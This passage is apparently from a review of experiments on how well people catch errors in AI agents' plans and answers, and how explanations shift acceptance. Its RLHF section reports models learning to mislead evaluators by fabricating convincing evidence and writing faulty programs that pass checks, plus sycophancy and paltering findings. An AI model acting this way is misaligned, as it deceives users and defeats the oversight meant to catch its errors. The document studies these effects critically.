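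Their argument also shows why verifying a plan can be harder than verifying a path through a maze. A highlighted path proves that an exit is reachable. If the user needs to know which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect the path to one exit to be little help, and the shortest paths to all three to be useful. Likewise, a link to the airport coach's timetable lets the user check that the plan will work, but she also needs the tram and train times to check that the coach is the fastest option.

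On this theory, an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Even if it misreports how the agent chose the coach, it can help the user check the choice if it leads her to the right timetables.

### Training on human approval

The third theory concerns how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers because those answers sound right, this training will reward the model for sounding right.

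Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table gives the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

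| Task | What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs overall, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained story model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, and the trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, wrong outputs misled people far less.

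The results for the story questions now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model's input left out the stories entirely, so its scores could reflect how persuasive an argument was but not whether it was true. The researchers repeated the training for the version based on chatbot users' preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

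Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two versions. They also found shortened text in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. The original researchers replied in a note published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that many companies also shorten text in training, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

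Someone who approves an itinerary without checking a timetable is in much the same position as a reward model without access to the story. If a company trained its agent on which plans users approved, it would reward plans that look right to people who have not checked them. Training the agent on whether its plans worked would reward persuasiveness less.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet after an update in April 2025. This was sycophancy, or excessive agreement with a user, which is related to but different from writing a convincing case for a bad plan. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes how a bias in people's preferences can pass through the reward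 model into a model's behaviour.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is closer to plan explanations because it measures misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. In marketplace conversations, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, from about 4% for paltering to about 10% for weasel words. Suppose an agent plans a coach trip and explains that "the train line is closed", while a faster tram is running. If the agent had the tram times, this explanation would be paltering.

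### Telling the theories apart

All three theories could be true at once, since each involves a different cause. Experiments could separate their effects by varying one cause at a time.

| Comparison | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or polished wording, with the same facts | More | More | Bias shifts towards approval; d′ stays about the same |
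| Without or with something that makes errors cheap to check | About the same or more | Fewer | d′ rises |
| The same model after less or more training on approval | About the same or more | More, and increasingly so | The effect grows with training; d′ may fall |

Palod and colleagues found that explanations arguing for an answer raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. This result fits the first row, but it does not show that fluency was the cause, because the explanations also added arguments. The second row applies only if the error shows up in what the user checks.

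### When good writing is a valid cue

Relying on fluency may be reasonable. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the usual explanation of the truth effect is that people have learned from experience that fluent statements tend to be true. *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations* found that fluency can improve sensitivity in a memory task, although it more often produces bias. If language models that write better also plan better, good writing could help users tell right plans from wrong ones.

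Suppose an older agent writes clumsily and gets 50 of 100 plans right, while a newer one writes well and gets 95 of 100 right. A user who approves every well-written plan and rejects every clumsy one accepts 95 of the 145 right plans and only 5 of the 55 wrong ones. Her d′ is about 1.7, even though she hasn't checked any plans, because the quality of the writing shows which agent produced each one. But if she then uses only the newer agent, every plan is well written, so she approves them all, including the five in every hundred that are wrong.

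Wording can also indicate whether a single model's answers are correct. Before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy sign of error. Training that removes such contradictions without correcting the answers makes good writing a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

Approving every plan can be sensible for a user who cannot spot the bad ones. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They argue that the person, when unsure, should accept the AI's answer, even though it will occasionally be wrong. This applies well to finding flights, where a good agent may make fewer mistakes than the traveller, but less well to judging whether a hotel suits her.

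## Experiments in which people judge language-model plans

Few experiments have tested how well people spot errors in language-model plans. The most detailed, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), found that participants trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. The plans were lists of steps with no separate text giving reasons for them. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge a plausible plan, but doesn't show how an explanation would affect their judgment.

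### Trust in flawed and correct plans

The researchers chose six everyday tasks, such as booking a return flight, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Each plan had a few main steps with more detailed steps under them. The agent later turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

The 248 online participants were in four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could edit the plans and two had to use them unchanged. Within each pair, one group could approve or correct each of the agent's actions, while for the other group the agent acted alone. Everyone did all six tasks in random order. For each plan, they answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome.

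He and colleagues report the answers as "calibrated trust", the share of people who trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. This share equals the correct acceptance rate for a correct plan, and subtracting it from 100% gives the false acceptance rate for a flawed plan. The table gives the converted figures for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Plan | Calibrated trust | Trusted the plan | Correct final results |
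|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0.11 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 0.21 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 0.10 | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | Correct | 0.94 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | Correct | 0.87 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 0.81 | 81% | 6% |

Averaging over the three tasks of each kind gives

$$\text{false acceptance} = \frac{89 + 79 + 90}{3} = 86\% \qquad \text{correct acceptance} = \frac{94 + 87 + 81}{3} \approx 87\%$$

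These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.06, meaning people barely distinguished correct plans from flawed ones, and a c of about −1.1, meaning they leaned heavily towards trusting the plans. Another 64 people saw the same unedited plans but could step in once the agent started acting. They trusted the flawed plans 89% of the time and the correct ones 87%. For the two groups together, both rates are 87%.

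In these two groups, the agent carried out the plan whatever participants answered, so a yes to this question was not quite an approval. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result, but nothing for a correct yes or no, and people about to spend their own money might check a plan more carefully.

### What was wrong with the flawed plans

Careful reading alone would not reveal some of the flaws. In the currency task, a customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan listed both exchanges under the same main step, but the agent took only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A participant who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. To see the flaw, participants had to remember the software's one-action rule from the tutorial.

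The credit card plan lacks a step that looks up the full card number from its last five digits. Even so, the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time. The 79% of people who trusted this plan were scored as wrong, although they were usually right about the outcome. The TV repair plan ends with an unnecessary step, notifying the user, for which the agent had no matching action. In the published example run, the agent sent the repair request twice.

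The Japan plan had the opposite problem. It was correct, but the agent carrying it out usually picked an itinerary that did not fit the request, and only 6% of the results were correct.

Because the question was about the outcome, the tasks can be regrouped by how they turned out. Three mostly ended correctly (the card payment, the alarms and the flight), and the other three mostly failed. People trusted the plans 87% of the time on average in both groups, so the poor detection doesn't depend on how one classifies the card payment and the Japan trip. However, nobody could have foreseen the Japan failure by reading the plan.

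All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskier. Participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (r = −0.29). That should have lowered trust in the flawed plans and made participants seem better at detecting flaws than they were, so perceived risk probably does not explain the result. But there were only three tasks of each kind, and banking differs from alarm-setting in other ways that might have raised trust.

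He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered the request well. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement. This explanation is plausible, but every participant saw plans in the same polished style. None saw the same steps written more clumsily or with reasons attached, so the experiment is evidence that participants were poor at catching errors, but not evidence of the cause.

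The plans also came from an old model. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a test in which three models each wrote plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, GPT-4o mini 28 and GPT-5 mini five. Most of the faults were broken links between steps or mismatched inputs, and the overall logic was usually sound. Flaws like those in the currency and credit card plans are therefore likely to be much rarer now. He and colleagues made half their items wrong, as Palod and colleagues did in their study of AI answers. A user of a current agent would meet a far smaller share of errors on simple tasks.

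### What happened when people could edit the plans

Editing a plan resembles debugging a program, so He and colleagues expected that asking people to edit a plan would make them read it more critically. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The researchers then scored every plan from 1 (misses part of the request) to 5 (covers everything, with all necessary details).

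| Task | Unedited plan | After editing, agent acts alone | After editing, user supervises the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Weekday alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Return flight | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Editing improved only the currency plan. It made no clear difference to the credit card plan and made the other four worse, including all three that had been correct. The final results followed the same pattern. In the currency task, the share of correct results rose from 0% without editing to 10% in one editing group and 13% in the other. In the alarm task, it fell from 95% and 89% in the groups without editing to 75% and 82% in the groups with it.

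The kinds of edits people made may partly explain the damage. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split a step in two 126 times. Deleting a step also removed everything under it, including some details the agent needed. One participant complained that the plans were "far too detailed", but someone who doesn't know how the agent uses a plan can mistake necessary details for clutter.

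Editing the plans did not help participants judge which ones to trust, either. Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in all four groups, the score a person would get by trusting every plan, correct or flawed. The conversion to acceptance rates does not work for the editing groups, because people ended up with different plans. Participants who could edit were less confident in the plans and reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

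Supervising the agent's actions helped more in one case. When people could reject the itinerary the agent picked for Japan, correct results rose from 6% to 23%. The plan had only a general step for choosing a route, but once the agent proposed a particular route, people could compare it with the request, although most still didn't catch the mismatch.

### Robot plans with explanations that contain the verdict

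Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared plans with and without explanations. In their puzzles, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms until each is in the correct place. Thirty participants judged two plans in each of four sessions and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. In one session, the plans came from a conventional planner and were always correct. In the other three, they came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half were wrong.

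| Session | When people accepted or rejected the plan | Correct decisions out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner, plan only | Before learning whether it was right | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o, plan only | Before learning whether it was right | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | After reading the explanation | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with refinement | After seeing a revised plan | 1.38 |

The rise from 1.52 to 1.76 with explanations is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Designers of approval screens can't treat it as evidence for explanations written by a language model, because the researchers wrote these explanations by hand and each one stated whether the plan was right. The explanation for a wrong plan might state that the robot never moves ball 4 from room 4 to room 1, while the explanation for a right plan stated that the plan satisfied the goal.

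The timing weakens the comparison further. In the plan-only sessions, people learned whether the plan was right only after they had made their decision. In the explanation session, they read the verdict first, so they only had to repeat it. They still got 12% of these decisions wrong, perhaps because some of them skipped the text or didn't believe it.

An agent usually fixes the faults it finds, so if it presents a faulty plan for approval, it has probably missed the fault and will tend to argue that the plan works. A fair test would have the model explain both its correct and its faulty plans, and would ask people for their decision at the same point with and without the explanation.

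The plan-only session is more informative than the headline result. One of its two plans was right and the other wrong, so the average number of correct decisions is the correct acceptance rate plus the share of wrong plans that people rejected:

$$1.52 = \text{correct acceptance} + (1 - \text{false acceptance})$$

People therefore accepted right plans 52 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about one point for He and colleagues' unedited plans. In the sessions with the conventional planner, where every plan was right, people accepted 88%. If they accepted GPT-4o's right plans at the same rate, they accepted about 36% of its wrong ones.

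A likely reason for the difference is that the robot puzzles include all the information needed to check a plan. Participants can trace where the robot and each ball are after every step, and see that the robot tries to leave a room it isn't in. Nobody can trace a bank transfer like this without knowing how the bank's software works. The bonuses for correct decisions may also have helped. The 52 points is a rough figure because there were only 30 people and two plans per session, but the contrast with He and colleagues' result is large.

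In the refinement session, people chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line on. Average trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale, while in the plan-only session it fell from 3.97 to 3.85. Accuracy was lower with refinement, at 1.38 compared with 1.52. Neither the higher trust nor the lower accuracy was statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself if given a chance to revise, and so checked the new plan less carefully. That would be worrying, since the same model wrote both versions. However, the trust ratings may simply reflect what people had been told before giving them. In the plan-only session, people gave their second rating just after learning whether the plan was right, and half the time it was wrong. In the refinement session, they gave it after seeing a new plan,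 without being told whether it was right.

### An itinerary with planted errors

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the Lisbon case. The researchers gave 77 participants 15 minutes to plan a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and participants could also use a search engine. The researchers had planted 20 errors in the chatbot's suggestions, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that are not in Copenhagen, and had told the chatbot to defend the errors plausibly if anyone asked.

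Overreliance here means the share of the 20 errors that ended up in a participant's itinerary. Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and looked for patterns associated with high or low overreliance. People who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs at a time. Those who kept few errors did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Some of them also spent time reading the instructions before turning to the chatbot, a pattern that never appeared among people who kept many errors.

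These patterns fit the idea that people accept errors when they don't stop to check, but the way errors were counted partly produces the patterns. Someone who pastes more text will bring in more errors even if she checks each sentence as carefully as anyone else, and a participant who listed only three attractions could not have kept many of the 20 errors. A better measure would divide the errors each person kept by the errors they had read.

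The instructions may also have encouraged acceptance. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and take the task seriously, and warned that they might otherwise be paid less. The experiment had no comparison group that planned the trip without the chatbot or with one that did not defend its errors, so it is unknown how much the chatbot's defence of its errors affected participants.

Another task in the same study did compare people's performance with and without a chatbot. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert or on the moon, once alone and once with a chatbot that gave a wrong ranking and justified it. They did worse with the chatbot. A few people hesitated and questioned the chatbot, then adopted its answer. A ranking isn't a plan, but a traveller who doubts a step in her itinerary may well also ask the agent to justify it, and the answer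 then comes from the source that made the error. Liu and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to stand by its mistakes, though, and a real agent might concede some of its own.

### Repairing plans

In the main study of *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, 13 people repaired plans for a team of AI agents that could search the web, calculate and write code. The starting plans could contain errors, and participants had to revise them until they produced the right answer. One task was to find the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players who had won the same award in different years. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh and colleagues also planted errors in plans, but for writing tasks.

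Ten of the 13 participants inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to find out what to change. Participants reached the right answer 71% of the time with simple editing tools and 63% of the time with a system that added AI tools for splitting, merging and rewriting parts of the plan. The sample is too small to conclude much from the difference.

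The finished plans scored about 2.9 out of 3 with the simple tools and 2.8 with the richer ones on whether they contained the essential steps. So nearly every plan had the steps it needed, yet around a third of the final answers were wrong. Some of these errors may have come from the agents that carried out the steps. Even so, a reader who checked only that every necessary step was present would have approved most of the plans that led to wrong answers.

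Participants also checked less as the session went on. At first they recalculated numbers and looked at intermediate results, but as they tired, they often accepted plausible results without checking. This finding comes from the researchers' observations, not a count of missed errors, and the sessions were long (70 to 171 minutes). But participants knew that the plans might be faulty, and a user approving her tenth plan of the day has less reason to suspect errors.

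### How developers and spreadsheet users review plans

Several coding agents have a "plan mode" in which they ask users to approve their intended changes. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use these plans. Six said they skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or went straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

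Accepting a plan without checking it closely is sometimes reasonable. Participants often did so because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. This works when a mistake in the plan will show up later and be easy to fix. Another participant skipped a section of a plan and later found that reading it would have saved half an hour during deployment. A traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket based on a plan can't rely on a later check, because the money can't be recovered.

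The interviews also suggest which errors people look for. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work. One participant described a plan that was impossible because it ignored a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed this error.

Felder and colleagues then had 16 developers review plans in the usual plan modes of Claude Code and Codex and in Waypoint, the team's own system, which turns the plan into a structured document that users can edit and comment on piece by piece. With Waypoint, more of the developers' changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also took longer, felt more in control and were more ready to accept the agent's intended work. That readiness is a good sign only if the plans were better after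 review. The developers engaged more with the content, which could help them find errors, but the review measures don't include how often they accepted plans known to be wrong.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compared how people who are not programmers used a spreadsheet agent with and without a plan mode. With plan mode, they stated more of their requirements, and in more detail, before the agent changed anything, mainly because the agent asked clarifying questions. They answered 88 of its 99 questions, and those answers contained 44% of all their requirements. Only 14% emerged after the agent had edited the spreadsheet. Tasks took somewhat longer with plan mode, at 10.4 minutes each instead of 8.8.

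This matters for errors that come from needs the user never mentioned, such as the hotel stairs in the Lisbon plan. Asking about those needs can prevent an error that people might miss when reviewing the plan. But this benefit comes from the conversation around the plan, and does not show that people judge the plan itself any better.

### Errors with and without a warning sign

Evidence on how people check an agent's finished work is also relevant, because the same people will review its plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied an agent that operates a computer and shows its user a long list of the steps it took, with summaries in between. People missed small errors that had large consequences, so the extra text evidently did not help them find the step that mattered.

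In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes wrote code that failed a visible check, and sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the faults when a check failed, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some had run only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread the evidence they had.

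In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that people check less once a system has done well for a while. One person became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A visible failure can restore attention, but by then the person has already accepted the bad output.

A plan awaiting approval is shorter than the finished work, so it is easier to read in full. But none of its steps have run yet, so there are no failed tests or rejected bookings to reveal errors. Unless a program checks the plan first, users get no warning of any error in it. Some errors are simple to check for. For example, software can look up whether a Tuesday flight from Manchester lands in Lisbon at 18:40 before it shows the traveller a plan that depends on it.

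## Experiments that vary the explanation beside an AI answer

Researchers have rarely shown people the same plan with and without an explanation, but they have often done this with single answers, such as the solution to an exam problem or a verdict on a news claim. In most of these experiments, explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. It is much less clear whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, partly because several of the experiments are too small to detect such an effect.

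### Five kinds of text beside exam answers

Palod and colleagues studied how an explanation affects people who cannot check the answer themselves. They took maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high school graduates, who could follow an argument about such a problem but would mostly struggle to solve it. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and was paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

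The experiment had five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, which is the raw text that R1 generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One group saw arguments that the answer was correct, and the other saw arguments for and against it. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the two acceptance rates, to the published figures.

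| Text beside the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

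In the study by Palod and colleagues, d′ was higher in all four arms with explanations than without them, and highest with reasoning traces. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 4. Taken at face value, these figures show that people became both more accepting and somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but if that were so, d′ should be about the same with and without them.

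The figures are too imprecise to take at face value, however. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two arms is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before researchers treat it as more than chance. No two arms differ by 14 points in how many wrong answers people accepted, and the largest gap is 11 points, between one-sided explanations and arguments on both sides. The true standard error is probably larger, because four judgments by one person tend to resemble each other and so carry less information than four judgments by different people.

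The gap in d′ between reasoning traces and answers alone is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.26, so this difference isn't established either. The best-supported difference is that people accepted more right answers when they saw a trace or a one-sided explanation than when they saw the answer alone. Both gaps are about 14 points, just over twice their standard errors, but neither would remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons with the answer-only arm.

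The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its table, false trust is highest in the answer-only arm. In a footnote, the researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited such participants for every arm. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when shown arguments for and against than when shown the answer alone. The paper describes these arguments as the only text with that result, but the summary of the trace had the same result.

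A more useful result from the same paper for someone designing an approval screen is that people rated one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answers.

People accepted 87% of answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of answers whose traces they did not. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of the others. Finding a trace helpful was therefore at best a weak sign that the answer was right, but people relied on it heavily.

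### How large such an experiment has to be

Suppose a new kind of explanation really does cut the false acceptance rate from 55% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an experiment needs this many judgments of wrong answers in each arm:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.55)}{(0.55 - 0.45)^2} \approx 390$$

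The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. If each person judges four wrong answers, 390 judgments per arm require 98 people per arm, or 490 across five arms. Palod and colleagues had about 125 people in total. An experiment of that size would miss a real ten-point fall about 70% of the time.

The formula assumes that all judgments are independent. If judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, to about 127 people per arm. Plans take longer to read, which makes the required sample harder to reach. If each participant had time for only two wrong plans, the experiment would need at least 195 people per arm.

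### Arguments for and against as a remedy

Palod and colleagues favour presenting both sides as the remedy. They compare it to peer review, in which referees list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. In their data, two-sided explanations gave nearly the same d′ as the reasoning trace, but without the shift towards accepting everything. This makes them the most promising arm, although the difference from a one-sided explanation could be due to chance.

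Even if the effect is real, showing both sides also leads users to reject more correct plans. Suppose the same rates held for 2,000 plans, of which 100 are wrong. Users would approve 1,406 correct plans and 58 wrong ones with one-sided explanations, and 1,286 correct plans and 47 wrong ones with two-sided explanations. Showing both sides would prevent 11 bad approvals but add 120 needless rejections, which is worthwhile only if a bad approval does at least about 11 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

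The remedy may also be harder to apply to plans than to exam problems. An exam answer is right or wrong, so a sound argument against it is evidence that it is wrong. But an excellent itinerary still has drawbacks, such as an early start or a higher price. A model told to argue against a good plan can always list some of these, and users may then reject plans that contain no error. And if the model has missed a real fault, such as an overlooked visa requirement, its argument against the plan will probably omit it too.

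### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that separates explanations from links to sources. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question. Each person saw one answer for each of the eight combinations of correct or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three web pages. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

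| Text beside the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

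Averaged over the cases with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 7. Each rate is based on 616 judgments, and both increases are clearly larger than chance. Sensitivity barely changed, from about −0.09 to −0.03, so the effect was close to a pure shift in bias toward agreement. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8.

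Participants rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65% without an explanation or sources to 28% with an explanation. This could matter for plans, because users often state their needs while discussing a plan, and a satisfied traveller may never mention that she can't manage stairs.

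Sources helped, but their benefit depends on their quality. All of the links were real and the pages were mostly accurate, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may open more links, which could explain some of that difference. Participants also said that links alone made an answer more credible, so an agent that cites irrelevant pages could gain trust without giving users anything useful to check.

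Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for instance, said the country has over two-thirds of South America's population but gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. The 70% is still striking, because the evidence against the answer was on the screen and checking it took only simple arithmetic.

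### More acceptance, little change in sensitivity

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a weaker version of the same pattern when the AI's advice was correct in 75% of cases. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

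People who saw explanations made more correct decisions overall. But when most of the advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will have this effect, and Mishra and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

Half of the participants also saw two separate assessments by the model, one based on photographs of the car and one on its specifications. Seeing these raised acceptance of right advice by about 5 percentage points and of wrong advice by about 6. The effect appeared when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Similarly, users might be more likely to accept an itinerary after reading that the hotel has good reviews and is close to the meeting, though neither fact bears on whether the dates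 are correct.

The next table compares answers without and with a one-sided explanation in the three experiments that report both acceptance rates.

| Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% | 0.16 → 0.44 | −0.18 → −0.42 |
| Hard factual questions | 70% → 79% | 73% → 80% | −0.09 → −0.03 | −0.58 → −0.82 |
| Used-car prices | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% | 0.27 → 0.35 | −0.39 → −0.49 |

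In all three experiments, c moves towards acceptance. Sensitivity also rises slightly in each, but by no more than chance could produce. Weighting each experiment by its precision and treating all judgments as independent gives an average rise in d′ of about 0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. The tasks differ enough that this average is only a rough guide, but it makes it unlikely that ordinary one-sided explanations greatly improve or worsen sensitivity.

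### Neutral and persuasive wording

Unlike those experiments, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how forceful the model's explanations were. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold, based on a short table of facts about the person. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation it wrote in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model's predictions were correct about 70% of the time. Participants learned the right answer after each of 20 decisions.

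The researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would make people follow the AI more and lower their accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions. People did follow the AI more when its answers came with explanations, most clearly when the explanations were neutral. With extremely persuasive explanations, reliance dropped back somewhat and people took longer to decide.

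This is the closest test so far of whether wording alone makes people accept more AI answers, and it gives little support to the idea that stronger rhetoric works better. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. An agent's explanation of a travel plan reads more like the neutral version, which was enough to raise reliance. The experiment did not test whether clumsy text would have raised it less, since even the neutral explanations came from a model that writes well.

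In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, whereas in the exam problems, acceptance of right answers rose more. The results probably differ because nobody can work out from a student's study hours and family background whether the student passed. An explanation of a wrong prediction can be reasonable, so people can't find the error by reading it closely.

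### Explanations that people can check

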